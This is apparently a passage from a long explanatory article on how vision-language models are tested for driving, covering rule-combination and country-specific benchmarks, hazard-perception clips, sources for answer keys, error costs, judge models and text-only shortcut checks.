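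Knowing more rules does not necessarily make a model better at choosing actions. Wei and colleagues tested this with BDD-OIA, a collection of real street scenes labelled with suitable actions and the reasons for them. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts both missed answers and wrongly added ones. Training on DriveQA's rule questions alone lowered one model's overall score for actions from 0.55 to 0.41. Training on BDD-OIA alone raised it to 0.71, and training on both raised it to 0.73. The rule questions therefore helped slightly, but only when combined with training on the task itself.

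### Why models passed the theory and failed the clips

In the hazard perception test, a developing hazard is something that will require the driver to act, for example by changing speed or direction. Each hazard is worth up to 5 points, and later responses score less. In an example from Pei and colleagues, successive frames 0.2 seconds apart are worth 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 points. A response half a second after the start would score 4 points, and one after 2.2 seconds would score nothing. A car driver needs 44 points out of 75 to pass.

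In the school zone, reacting one second late can more than double the deceleration needed to stop in time. Suppose the child steps off the kerb when the ego vehicle is 25 m away and travelling at 50 km/h. A driver who brakes immediately can stop in time by decelerating at about 3.9 m/s². A driver who reacts one second later has already travelled 14 m and would have to brake at 8.7 m/s², which is close to the limit on a dry road.

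Pei and colleagues gave 54 official clips to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as sequences of still frames. For each frame, the model had to answer 1 for a hazard or 0 for none, and describe any hazard it reported. GPT-4o reported a hazard in 270 of the 272 frames that contained one, but also in 1,139 of the 1,223 frames that did not.

GPT-4o raised false alarms on 93% of the harmless frames, and only 19% of its alarms were correct. A program that answered "hazard" every time would have done almost as well, because 18% of all frames contained hazards. GPT-4o mini was a little more selective, with false alarms on 79% of the harmless frames.

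The researchers then scored whole hazards instead of frames. A hazard counted as detected if the model's alarm overlapped with it sufficiently, which they measured as

overlap = time covered by both alarm and hazard / time covered by either

If a hazard lasts 1 second and falls within a 5-second alarm, the overlap is 0.2. GPT-4o scored all 270 available points with an overlap threshold of 0.2, 135 points (50%) with 0.5, and 35 points with 0.7. The official pass mark is about 59%, so GPT-4o would pass only at the lowest threshold.

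These scores hardly measure reaction time. At every threshold, the total is exactly five points for each hazard detected, so no detected hazard lost a point for lateness. That makes sense if the alarm was usually on before the hazard began. The false alarms are better evidence than the point totals that the models failed.

The researchers also shortened the clips to about 5.5 seconds each, judging by the 1,495 frames taken at 0.2-second intervals. Learners have to pick out the hazard from a full minute of mostly harmless driving, and clips of that length would give an over-cautious model many more chances to raise a false alarm.

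Pei and colleagues suggest three reasons for the models' excessive caution: the models had no special training on driving, their general training may have penalised underestimating a risk more than overestimating it, and the instructions may have encouraged alarms. They did not test these explanations separately. In one example, GPT-4o reported a pedestrian standing on the pavement near the kerb and advised slowing down in case they stepped out. Many driving instructors would approve of that advice, but the pedestrian is not a developing hazard in the official key.

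The theory questions would not reveal this preference for caution, because the cautious answer is often correct there, as it is in AgentDrive. In one question, parked vehicles block the view at the end of a road, and the correct answer is to stop and then edge forward carefully. In the clips, a model that prefers caution raises an alarm at nearly every moment, so the driver learns nothing from it.

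### When two rules conflict

Most of these questions test one rule at a time, but on the road several may apply at once. *DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how models combine rules, using about 70,000 multiple-choice questions. The rules come from the United States, China, Britain, Japan and Australia. Each question names the country and includes four frames from a simulated scene alongside the text.

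A language model split the official rules into single statements of what a driver must, may or must not do in a given situation. It labelled a rule "static" if it depends on something fixed, such as a sign or a road marking, and "dynamic" if it depends on other road users. Software then paired rules about the same action, and the labels determined the level of difficulty. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each level. The last column shows results for a version with a written description instead of pictures.

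| Level | Rules that apply | GPT-5 pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-VL 8B | GPT-5 pro, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One rule | 86.9 | 83.8 | 72.5 | 89.2 |
| 2 | Two compatible static rules | 83.7 | 82.2 | 66.6 | 87.0 |
| 3 | Two compatible dynamic rules | 72.1 | 71.0 | 63.8 | 77.5 |
| 4 | One static and one dynamic rule, compatible | 69.8 | 69.6 | 55.4 | 75.8 |
| 5 | One rule requires what another forbids | 44.2 | 44.0 | 35.0 | 47.4 |

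At level 5, a fixed order of priority settles which rule wins:

1. Pedestrian safety
2. Making way for emergency vehicles
3. Instructions from a person directing traffic
4. Traffic lights
5. Traffic signs
6. Road markings
7. Right of way between road users
8. Defensive driving
9. Emergency exceptions

Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting at a red light, and a police officer in the junction waves it through. One rule forbids entering the junction on red, and another requires drivers to follow the officer's signals. Both concern the same action, so this is a level 5 conflict. An invented question might offer these options:

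- A. Wait for the green light.
- B. Proceed as the officer directs.
- C. Move over the stop line and wait there for green.
- D. Turn round and take another road.

The officer's signal overrides the light, so the answer is B. A model that relies on caution would probably choose A, which sounds safest but blocks the traffic the officer is trying to clear. The answer changes if a pedestrian is still on the crossing. Pedestrian safety ranks above the officer's signal, so the ego vehicle should let the pedestrian finish crossing before it moves off.

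To answer from pictures, a model has to notice the officer, recognise that the gesture is meant for the ego vehicle, and know which instruction takes priority. A written description can make the first two steps unnecessary. But at level 5, adding one raised GPT-5 pro's score by only 3 points, so most of the difficulty seems to be in deciding which instruction takes priority.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues also told the model that wrote the questions not to make the safest option automatically correct. This stops a model from scoring well by always choosing the safest option, which may have been possible in AgentDrive. A low score at level 5 may therefore partly reflect a general preference for caution, which these questions are designed to penalise.

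Thirty drivers answered 100 randomly chosen questions from each level and got more than 98% right, which supports the answer key, but other details raise doubts about it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions, and then Claude, GPT-5 pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro all had to approve each one before people checked a 5% sample. These three models approved every level 5 answer in the test, but when they had to choose an answer themselves, they agreed with the key only 43% to 44% of the time. Recognising a good answer with its explanation alongside is easier than finding it, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the models were too lenient. The instructions for writing single-rule questions also include a sample whose explanation supports option A, pulling over for an ambulance, although the answer field is marked B.

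The paper applies its order of priority to all five countries but cites only two Chinese laws for it. The order also leaves some conflicts unclear, because weather has no place of its own in it. Two speed rules conflict if no speed satisfies both, as when a motorway has a minimum of 110 km/h and thick fog imposes a maximum of 30 km/h. If the minimum comes from a sign and slowing down for fog counts as defensive driving, a literal reading would require the driver to do 110 km/h in fog.

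Scores fall further as the number of rules increases. At level 5, GPT-5 pro scored 44.2% with two rules and 34.8% with five. At level 2, where the rules don't conflict, its score fell from 83.7% to 61.3%. Step-by-step reasoning and extracts from the rule books raised Qwen3-VL 8B's level 5 score from 35.0% to 40.9%, and training on DriveCombo raised it to 60.2%. The extracts may have helped so little because a rule book usually states each rule separately and leaves the reader to work out which one takes priority.

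### The same school zone in six countries

Unlike DriveCombo, *GEODRIVE-BENCH* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) doesn't name the country in its questions. Its 5,053 multiple-choice questions use real driving scenes from six countries. The model has to infer the country from clues such as number plates, signs and road markings, and then apply the local rule. Many of the wrong options would be right in another country.

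The researchers defined 13 situations, including school zones, in which national rules or habits differ. They recorded an expected action for each country and compiled a handbook of each country's traffic rules.

| Country | Scene | Expected action | Speed limit in the handbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Flashing sign, children near the kerb | Reduce speed, prepare to stop | Often a signed 20 mph (32 km/h) |
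| United States | School sign with flashing lights | Obey the reduced limit | As posted, under the stated conditions |
| China | School gate with pick-up traffic | Slow down substantially | No national figure, commonly 30 km/h |
| Japan | Narrow street with children | Slow down, be ready to stop | No national figure, many 30 km/h zones |
| Singapore | School zone with a crossing guard | Slow down, yield strictly | 40 km/h when the zone is active |
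| India | School sign, children or pedestrians | Slow to 25 km/h or less | 25 km/h where signs indicate it |

In the invented school-zone item, option B is to decelerate to 30 km/h. That speed satisfies the limit given in the question and would be slow enough for an active school zone in Singapore, but it is 5 km/h too fast under the expected action for India. Slowing from 50 to 25 km/h within 25 m takes only slightly harder braking than slowing to 30 km/h (2.9 m/s² compared with 2.5 m/s²). A model that gets this wrong lacks local knowledge, but doesn't necessarily lack driving skill.

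The Indian answer is uncertain, however. The school-zone entry applies the 25 km/h limit to all school zones, while one part of the handbook applies it only where signs indicate it, and another part says that India has no single national limit for school zones. The two sources also disagree about turning left at a red light in India, which one treats as forbidden by default and the other as generally allowed. Since the researchers used this material to write and check questions, a model could lose points for a correct answer. Human experts reviewed about a tenth of the candidate questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the full set, after its verdicts on the experts' sample matched theirs 91% of the time.

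The researchers tested seven open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and deliberately left out the leading commercial models. The table shows the results for InternVL3-8B, which had the highest overall score, 61.0%, when answering directly. The region questions require the model to work out the country and then answer a question about a rule that may not be visible in the scene.

| Questions | China | US | Britain | Japan | Singapore | India |
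|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 75.3 | 93.4 | 84.2 | 17.6 | 80.1 | 87.3 |
| Prediction | 67.2 | 73.7 | 64.0 | 62.9 | 70.4 | 80.1 |
| Planning | 64.7 | 83.0 | 73.8 | 84.5 | 80.4 | 78.8 |
| Region | 48.6 | 39.0 | 33.8 | 27.1 | 33.3 | 43.3 |
| Perception, with the rule supplied | 73.7 | 94.9 | 84.6 | 95.8 | 83.3 | 86.3 |

The model's perception score for Japan, 17.6%, is below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must have favoured particular wrong answers. Japan's stop sign is a red triangle pointing downwards, a shape that means "give way" in many other countries. When the prompt included the relevant Japanese rule, the score rose to 95.8%, so the model could evidently see the sign. Its planning score for Japan was the highest of the six, so its weakness was in interpreting the signs rather than in dealing with Japanese roads in general.

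In an example from the same study, InternVL3 correctly identified four countries from clues such as Japanese writing and Indian auto-rickshaws. It then treated a yellow diamond as the school warning sign in all four, which is right for Japan but wrong for Britain, India and China.

Commercial models may share some of this unevenness. In DriveCombo, six commercial models averaged about 86% on single rules from the United States and China, 79% on Australian rules and 74% on Japanese ones, even though the questions named the country.

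Supplying the rule raised InternVL3-8B's overall score to 77.2%, but part of that gain comes from the rule acting as a hint. With the rule and no picture, the model scored 65.5%, more than with the picture and no rule. It also tended to rely on whatever rule it received. Its perception score fell from 88.3% to 62.7% when the researchers supplied an irrelevant rule from the right country. A car that looks up local rules would therefore need a reliable way to find the relevant one.

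Ma, Xiao and Jiang also tried to train the rules into the models. One copy of a model answered with access to the handbook, and a second copy was trained to imitate the first without the handbook. This raised InternVL3-8B's score to 77.3% with no rule in the prompt. The training used the same 5,053 questions as the test, though without their answers, so the result doesn't show how the model would do on new questions.

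### What a driving licence assumes about the candidate

An examiner can learn a lot from a person's written test because someone who understands a question about giving way to the car on the right can normally also look at an intersection and see which car that is. GPT-4o answered nearly all of DriveQA's text questions about intersections correctly, but only 50% to 60% of its picture questions about them.

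Fifty questions can also represent knowledge of a whole rule book if the candidate's knowledge is fairly even. A learner who recognises 97% of one country's signs may not know some signs abroad, but is unlikely to score below chance there. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, another model in GeoDrive-Bench, scored 97.0% on American perception questions and 16.4% on Japanese ones. A high score on one sample of questions is therefore weaker evidence of such a model's wider knowledge than of a person's.

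Language models may also have seen the questions before. Wei and colleagues point out that models trained on text from the web may have seen driver handbooks and practice tests, and Pei and colleagues took their questions from a public website. Learners rehearse such questions too, and some simply memorise them, but they also practise driving, where they have to recognise the same situations from behind the wheel.

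The hazard test also requires learners to respond in real time, while the clip keeps running. A model instead receives stored frames and is scored on which frame it flags, however long it takes to answer. Over an internet connection, GPT-4o answered 2.2 text questions per second with a single letter each, whereas the clips have five frames per second and each alarm also requires a written report. At 2.2 answers per second, even a one-letter answer takes about 0.45 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 6 m.

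The closest equivalent to a practical driving test in these four projects is a small experiment by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, who turned DriveCombo scenes into 15 short routes in the CARLA simulator. They tested two older driving models, UniAD-Base and VAD, and each completed only two of the 15 routes successfully. UniAD-Base had a driving score of 27.6 on these routes, compared with 45.8 on Bench2Drive. Neither model had taken the question test, and none of the language models that took it drove the routes.

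## Which action counts as correct, and how answers are scored

In the merge example, the right answer depended on the question, with A correct for the physics question and C for the policy question. When the question is only "What should the ego vehicle do?", test developers need another basis for the answer key. The main options are what a recorded driver did, what the law requires, what annotators judge best and what proves safe in simulation.

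### Four sources for an answer key

A recorded drive is the easiest source of correct answers, because they come with the data. In Commit2Drive, a model commits to a decision before a planner draws the path. Zhang and colleagues read the correct decision from the next 3 seconds of an expert's path, so the decision always matches the path, but the path shows only one choice. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* points out that several futures are usually acceptable, and that a model that learns to copy the recorded one may lose points for other safe behaviour.

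Traffic law doesn't depend on what one driver did, and anyone can look it up. But it is better for ruling actions out than for choosing among the rest. Rules can also conflict, so DriveCombo needed an order of priority. Many ordinary driving decisions, such as how much room to leave around a plastic bag, have no specific rule.

Annotators can judge such cases directly. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of rare scenes from the robotaxi company Waymo, of a kind that makes up less than 0.03% of its driving. Experts scored three possible 5-second paths for each scene from 0 to 10, and at least one path had to score above 6. A model's score depends on how closely its path matches the ones the experts rated highly. This takes a lot of the experts' time, and they are judging situations they were never in.

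The fourth source is simulation. NAVSIM, a test used by *NoRD* (2026) and many other driving projects, simulates the path a model plans for the next 4 seconds and scores it for safety, progress and comfort. The other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the model's car does. Xu and colleagues add that the software needs the position and future movement of everything nearby, which is impractical for something like a flock of birds. It also heavily penalises leaving the road, although that is sometimes the best way to avoid a crash.

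For the two invented examples, the four sources might give these answers:

| Source | The merge | The school zone |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded driver | Whatever the driver did | Whatever the driver did, even above the limit |
| Law | C | B or C |
| Annotators | Probably C, perhaps B | B or C |
| Replay of recorded traffic | All four over 3 seconds; B, C and D over 5 | All four |

The last row shows how much a replay's result depends on its settings. If the ego vehicle merges at once and holds 25 m/s, the replayed car behind stays at 30 m/s. After 3 seconds they are still 5 m apart, so the merge looks safe, but by 5 seconds they have collided. A real driver would have braked gently. In the school zone, the child stood still in the recording and therefore stands still in every replay, so even "keep speed" causes no collision.

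Some developers combine sources. Zhang and colleagues treat the expert's decision as correct and check the alternatives in simulation. For each alternative, they keep the expert's route but change the speed to match the decision, run the result against the recorded traffic, and mark the alternative as infeasible if it ends in a collision. A vision-language model then checks whether each alternative is safe and legal.

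### Turning motion into labels

A recorded path is a series of positions and speeds, so turning it into a multiple-choice answer such as "yield" requires rules for which motions count as which word. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) published some of their rules in *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-Based Memory*. Their agent writes short notes about what it has seen and rereads them a few seconds later. To prepare its data, they had a model label each clip with decisions from a fixed list, based on the video and the vehicle's motion.

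| | Decisions with priority | Generic decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | yield, stop, overtake, search for a gap, adapt speed | keep distance, resume speed |
| Steering | lane change, nudge, turn, merge, split | keep lane |

If a decision from the middle column is clearly present, the model must choose it over a generic one. Among the steering decisions, lane changes and nudges (small sideways movements, for example around a parked car) take priority. Without these rules, most of any drive would be labeled "keep lane".

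The rule doesn't settle every case. In option C of the merge, the driver slows from 25 to 20 m/s, waits for the faster car to pass and then moves over. "Yield", "search for a gap" and "adapt speed" all describe this, and the published excerpts of the instructions don't rank them, so a question with "yield" as the answer and "adapt speed" as a distractor would have two right answers. The labels also partly describe the driver's reason, which a path doesn't contain. In the school zone, a driver who slows to 30 km/h because of the sign is adapting their speed, and one who does so because of the child is arguably yielding, but the recorded speeds could be identical.

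Projects also define the same actions differently. Yan and colleagues count slowing down on the way to a traffic light as "stop". *CoLT-Drive* (Tang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) labels only the immediate response, so a vehicle braking for a red light 80 m ahead would count as slowing down. With a 3-second window like the one in Commit2Drive, the label can also depend on how hard the driver brakes. A vehicle braking gently from 50 km/h, at 2.5 m/s², takes 5.6 seconds to stop. After 3 seconds it is still travelling at 23 km/h, so the label may be "slow down" even if the driver is braking to a complete stop.

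Scoring whether a car stopped requires a definition of "stopped". When Yan and colleagues selected clips of junctions where every driver has a stop sign, they defined a stop as a speed of at most 0.3 m/s for at least 0.2 seconds. When they scored the paths that models planned for those clips, they used a limit of 0.5 m/s, so a car moving at 0.4 m/s counts as stopped in the score but would not have counted during clip selection. To succeed, a planned stop must also begin between 1.4 seconds before and 0.7 seconds after the recorded one. Their agent succeeded in 89% of cases and failed to stop at all in 5%. For NVIDIA's much larger Alpamayo 2 Super, the figures were 79% and 16%. Stricter or looser thresholds would change all four percentages.

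### How far drivers agree with one another

Who supplies the answer key matters mainly when competent drivers give different answers. *Robusto-2* (Cespedes, Chincha and colleagues, 2026) compared ten drivers from Lima, ten from New York and ten vision-language models. The drivers were licensed students, mostly aged 18 to 30. All thirty participants, human and model, answered 20 questions about each of the same twenty 5-second dashcam clips, half of them from each city. Some questions asked for facts, some for ratings from 1 to 10, some for responses to hypothetical situations, and some for reasoning, for example about who had right of way. The study had no answer key, so it measures agreement, not correctness.

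The two groups of drivers gave similar ratings for qualities such as hazard and clutter. The standardised difference between them (the gap between the averages divided by the typical spread) was only 0.13, compared with 0.75 between the Lima drivers and the models. Average ratings for clips from the two cities differed by only 0.08 points, although with so few clips the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.4 points or more.

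People agreed much less on hypothetical questions, such as what would have had to happen for a crash to occur. Their answers varied so much that the pattern of the models' answers matched the group's better than individual people's answers did. People could also disagree about practical questions, such as whether it is currently safe for pedestrians to cross in a Lima clip where a man walks into the road. A driver from Lima thought it was safe, because the traffic was slow and other situations in Peru are worse. A driver from New York thought it wasn't, because there was no crossing and cars were approaching. They seem to have seen the same things and applied different standards, and a yes-or-no answer key would mark one of them wrong.

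Cespedes and colleagues had a language model compare the written answers in pairs, scoring each pair from +2 for the same conclusion to −2 for a direct contradiction. The average over all pairs was 0.16, which indicates very slight agreement. Typical traffic would probably produce a higher average, because the researchers chose the 20 clips from a set of 200 largely for how much the models disagreed about them. Two Gemini models averaged 0.90 with each other, while the open models averaged 0.34.

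A single answer from a model can also be partly luck. The researchers asked each model every question 20 times. Repeated ratings for the same question and clip had a standard deviation of 1.13 points, more than the 0.85 points by which ratings varied from clip to clip.

None of these questions asked people to choose a manoeuvre, so the study can't show how often drivers would pick the same one. CoLT-Drive comes closer to measuring this. Tang and colleagues edited rare objects, such as a shopping cart or a fallen tree, into images of 29 driving scenes. Three reviewers, working from a shared guide, then independently listed every acceptable combination of a speed action and a steering action. Their lists were identical for 78.5% of 1,768 images, and they had to discuss the rest.

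### When more than one action is acceptable

Suppose half of competent drivers would choose B in the school zone and the other half would choose C. If the answer key accepts only B, competent drivers will average 50% on this item. A model that also scores 50% on such items may be as good as those drivers, or unable to tell a good action from a bad one.

Tang and colleagues avoid this by accepting any combination on the reviewers' agreed list. For instance, if an object sticks out from the left, the list may include "slow down, nudge right", but it never includes an unsafe swerve. The small model Qwen3-VL-2B scored 50.3%. Ordinary training on driving data lowered its score to 32.4%, and the researchers' own training method raised it to 60.8%. They attribute the drop to the training data, which contains far more common behaviour than rare situations. A test with an answer key drawn from similar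 recordings might have missed the problem, because it would reward the common behaviour.

Longer lists of acceptable answers also make guessing easier. In an example from Yan and colleagues, a model has to choose among six possible orders in which three cars arrived at a junction. Arrivals within half a second of each other count as simultaneous, and in each option, one car came no later than the next. The car on the left arrived 0.4 seconds before the ego vehicle, and the third car came much later. Two of the six options are therefore true, and the model is told to choose any correct one. If the scoring accepts both, a random guess is right one time in three instead of one in six.

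A list of acceptable actions also treats every action on it as equally good and all others as equally bad. Ratings like Waymo's keep more detail, since a path can score 4 or 9. Another solution is to state the criterion in the question. The merge had a single defensible answer once the question required giving priority to motorway traffic and keeping a two-second gap.

### Accuracy, guessing and margins of error

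*Accuracy* is the share of questions answered correctly. It means little without the *chance level* and the *majority-answer baseline*. The chance level is the average score from random guessing, which is 25% with four options and one correct answer, and 16.7% with six. The majority-answer baseline is the score from always giving the test's most common correct answer.

The baseline score, from always giving the most common answer, can be far above chance, as with DriveLM's questions about the ego vehicle's next movement, where "going straight" is usually right. Yan and colleagues checked for this before they wrote their questions. In their clips, the ego vehicle moved off after the other car in 66.5% of cases, before it in 18.8% and at the same time in 14.8%. They therefore dropped questions about the order of departure and kept those about the order of arrival, where the most common answer,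 also "after", was right in only 42.6% of cases.

A score is also an estimate from a limited number of questions. If *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of questions, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

If someone repeatedly drew new sets of questions of the same kind and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true success rate. For a model that scores 50% on 40 questions, the margin is 1.96 · √(0.5 · 0.5/40) = 0.155, or 15.5 percentage points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. With 2,000 questions and the same score, the margin is 2.2 points, so it matters whether AgentDrive's scores come from 40 questions per type or many more.

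The formula fails when a score is close to 0% or 100%. GPT-5 Chat answered all of AgentDrive's policy questions correctly, so *p* = 1 and the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the model could never make a mistake. But a model that is right 93% of the time would answer 40 questions in a row correctly about once in 18 attempts.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If they were, CoLT-Drive's 3,536 samples would give its best score of 60.8% a margin of 1.6 points. But all the samples come from the same 29 scenes, and half are versions of the other half with the moving vehicles removed. A model that misreads the layout of one scene may get dozens of related samples wrong. At the extreme, if each scene counted as only one observation, the margin would be about 18 points. The true margin is between these two figures. This uncertainty matters less for comparing two models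 on the same test, because they face the same easy and hard scenes, than for predicting how a model would do on other roads.

### Scoring answers in free text

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) scores multiple-choice answers by the letter chosen, but uses a language model to grade the reasoning from 0 to 2 on criteria such as whether it refers to the right place in the scene and whether it fits the answer. Free-form answers also need this kind of judge.

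Older methods count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. Suppose the reference for the merge is "Decelerate and merge behind the car." The answer "Accelerate and merge behind the car" would score well because it differs by only one word, while "Slow down, let it pass, then join" would score badly, although it is right.

For LingoQA, Marcu and colleagues trained a small language model, Lingo-Judge, to score answers better. It receives the question, a person's answer and the tested model's answer, but not the video, and outputs the probability that the tested answer is correct. The test has 500 questions about 100 short clips, and each question has two reference answers written by people. Lingo-Judge compares the tested answer with each reference in turn, and the higher probability counts. Having two references partly protects against the single-key problem, but a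 good answer that resembles neither may still lose points.

The researchers had people rate the answers of 17 models and compared those ratings with Lingo-Judge's scores. In 2023 they reported a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 means identical rankings. Scoring with GPT-4 reached 0.94, and BLEU, a common measure of shared phrases, reached 0.84. Lingo-Judge took about 10 seconds to score the whole test, while GPT-4 took more than 13 minutes.

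Lingo-Judge still makes mistakes despite its high rank correlation. It was correct on 95% of a separate set of answers that people had labelled, which would mean about 25 wrong verdicts in a test of 500 questions. These errors largely cancel out in the total if some favour the model and others count against it. They are less likely to cancel out if the model tends to write in a way that misleads the judge, such as giving long, confident answers. Lingo-Judge was also trained on early models' answers to the test's own questions, so it may be less reliable with newer models that write differently.

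The Qwen team found Lingo-Judge lenient and inconsistent across situations, so it used one of its own large models as the judge instead. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* scored 77.8% under this stricter judge, compared with 79.4% under Lingo-Judge. The difference is smaller than the margin of error for 500 questions, about 3.6 points. But we can't tell from one model's total whether the two judges would rank several models differently.

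Some evidence also suggests that judge models favour models from their own family. The judge in the Lima and New York study was a Qwen model, as were two of the ten models it assessed. The average agreement between people and models was 0.218 with those two included and −0.004 without them. If each model counts equally, the two must have averaged about 1.1. Cespedes and colleagues attribute most of this difference to the shared family. The two models may really have answered more like people, but testing that would require a judge from an unrelated family. On a sample of 73 pairs, the judge agreed only moderately with a human annotator, scoring 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

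### What the Qwen team found wrong with existing tests

Before testing its model, the Qwen team reviewed existing sets of driving questions and found three faults. First, the quality of the answers is uneven, and many reference answers can't be worked out from the images. For example, a driver may have slowed down because of a siren, which cameras don't record. Second, scoring answers by how closely their wording matches the reference answers rewards a model for imitating their style. Third, many questions are either too detailed, such as asking for the exact number of pedestrians, or too general, such as asking for a description of the scene. Neither kind shows whether a model understands the risks or what other road users are doing.

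The team gives no figures for how common each fault is. The first fault clearly doesn't affect all tests equally, since people did very well on LingoQA. The team kept LingoQA, chose four other public tests that use multiple-choice questions or a judge model, and added two of its own. The table compares *Qwen-Drive-1.0* with Qwen3.5-4B, the general-purpose model it started from.

| Test | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen-Drive-1.0 |
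|---|---|---|
| LingoQA | 70.4 | 77.8 |
| Ego3D-Bench, spatial questions | 62.8 | 61.0 |
| VLADBench, many separate driving skills | 65.4 | 66.5 |
| SURDS, spatial reasoning | 53.0 | 66.1 |
| WaymoQA, all questions | 67.1 | 74.5 |
| WaymoQA, safety questions only | 62.5 | 70.7 |
| Average of the above | 63.5 | 69.4 |
| Own test of reasons and decisions | 2.6 | 41.3 |
| Own test of decisions in Chinese cities | 59.0 | 71.0 |

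The average rose by 5.9 points, but the gains were uneven, and the score for spatial questions with options fell slightly. The average also counts WaymoQA's safety questions twice, once on their own and again in the overall WaymoQA score.

The largest gain, from 2.6% to 41.3%, is the hardest to interpret. In this test, a model explains a decision, and another Qwen model checks whether the explanation names the right object and action. The team had trained its model on explanations of the same kind. Qwen3.5-4B got 59% of the decisions in Chinese cities right, so its 2.6% here probably reflects unfamiliarity with the expected type of answer as well as weak reasoning. The team gives a similar warning about Alpamayo 1.5, another driving model, whose low score may come from trouble with the instructions and input format.

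The test of decisions in Chinese cities is better evidence. Experts wrote its answer key, and the team says its training data contained nothing comparable. The scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests the test has 200 questions. That would give each model's score a margin of error of about 6 or 7 points, so chance would not easily explain a gain of 12 points.

### Why the more accurate model can be the more dangerous one

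Accuracy counts every mistake equally. In the school zone, the mistakes have very different consequences, as the stopping distances show. For a vehicle with speed *v*, reaction time *t* and deceleration *a*,

stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

With a reaction time of 1 second and firm braking at 6 m/s², the distances are:

| Speed | Reaction | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) | 13.9 m | 16.1 m | 30 m |
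| 30 km/h (8.3 m/s) | 8.3 m | 5.8 m | 14 m |

The child is 25 m away. If the child steps into the road, a vehicle already travelling at 30 km/h stops 11 m short of the child. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h hits the child at about 28 km/h.

The question describes that second case, where the choice between B and C matters less than it seems. With the same reaction time and braking, a driver who chooses B slows to 30 km/h after 24 m, just before reaching the child, while a driver who chooses C passes the same point at 28 km/h. Either driver should have slowed down before the scene in the question begins.

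Suppose a test has 100 such items, each with two possible answers, keep speed or slow down. In 80 of them the school limit is inactive, so keeping speed is correct. In the other 20 it is active, so the vehicle should slow down. A model that always slows down scores 20%. A model that always keeps its speed scores 80%, even though it drives past the school too fast in all 20 items where the limit is active.

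Scoring by penalty points makes the difference visible. If a needless slow-down adds 1 point and a missed slow-down adds *r* points, always keeping speed totals 20*r* points and always slowing down totals 80. The totals are equal at *r* = 4, and above that, always slowing down is better. The table adds two invented models whose answers depend on the scene.

| | Accuracy | Missed slow-downs | Needless slow-downs | Cost, r = 1 | Cost, r = 4 | Cost, r = 10 |
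|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep speed | 80% | 20 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 200 |
| Always slow down | 20% | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Model X | 88% | 10 | 2 | 12 | 42 | 102 |
| Model Y | 86% | 6 | 8 | 14 | 32 | 68 |

Model X is more accurate than model Y, but Y has the lower total penalty when a missed slow-down counts more than 1.5 times as much as a needless one. At *r* = 10, X does worse than a model that always slows down.

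The right value of *r* is a matter of judgment, because usually no child steps into the road when a driver fails to slow down. But 4 is almost certainly too low. Covering 100 m takes 4.8 seconds longer at 30 km/h than at 50 km/h, so if delay were the only downside of slowing down, *r* = 4 would treat speeding past a school as being as bad as losing about 19 seconds. A very high value would favour models that brake indiscriminately, much as GPT-4o raised alarms in the hazard perception clips. Needless braking is also risky when another car is close behind.

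The break-even point also depends on the mix of items. It equals (1 − *q*)/*q*, where *q* is the share of items in which slowing down is correct. With 20 such items in 100 it is 4, and with one in 100 it is 99. A developer could therefore reverse the ranking of the two fixed strategies just by adding items with an inactive limit. Reporting the two error rates separately avoids this. Model X misses 50% of the necessary slow-downs and slows down unnecessarily in 2.5% of the other items, while the rates for model Y are 30% and 10%. Anyone who knows how often the limit is active on a route can then work out the error penalty for that route.

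## Whether the answer depends on what the cameras show

Suppose the merge question comes with a photograph from the rear camera instead of distances and speeds. A model can still choose the correct answer, C ("decelerate and merge behind"), without using the photograph. If most merging questions in the test have that answer, the model may have learned the pattern. The question may mention the rear camera, which suggests that something is coming from behind. The model could also have learned from driving manuals that joining traffic gives way.

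Xie and colleagues found all of these shortcuts in DriveLM. The recorded cars mostly drove straight, so many of its answers are "going straight" (78.6% for the ego vehicle's next movement), and training on them encourages a model to memorise that answer. Other questions identify an object by its camera and its position in the picture. A vehicle in the middle of the front view is probably heading the same way as the ego vehicle, so a model can guess its movement from the coordinates alone. General knowledge helps most with open questions. When asked which actions could cause a collision, a model can give a good answer for almost any scene with "sudden acceleration or a lane change".

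### The same questions without the pictures

The simplest check is a *text-only run*, in which a model takes the same test with the images removed or blacked out. Xie and colleagues did this in January 2025 as part of a benchmark called DriveBench. They resampled questions from DriveLM to make the answers less one-sided, then tested 12 models on clean images, images damaged in 15 ways, and completely black images.

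The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions that six of the models answered correctly. The perception questions are about how a particular object is moving and have three options, so guessing would score 33%. The questions about the ego vehicle's movement have four options.

| | Perception, with images | Perception, without | Ego movement, with images | Ego movement, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
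| People | 93.3 | – | 69.5 | – |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 | 25.5 | 24.0 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 | 36.5 | 40.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 32.5 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0 | 56.5 | 30.0 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0 | 23.5 | 23.0 | 36.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 | 26.5 | 30.0 |

GPT-4o scored as well on perception questions without the pictures as with them. The models' scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests there were 200 questions of each type. That would give a margin of error of about 7 points.

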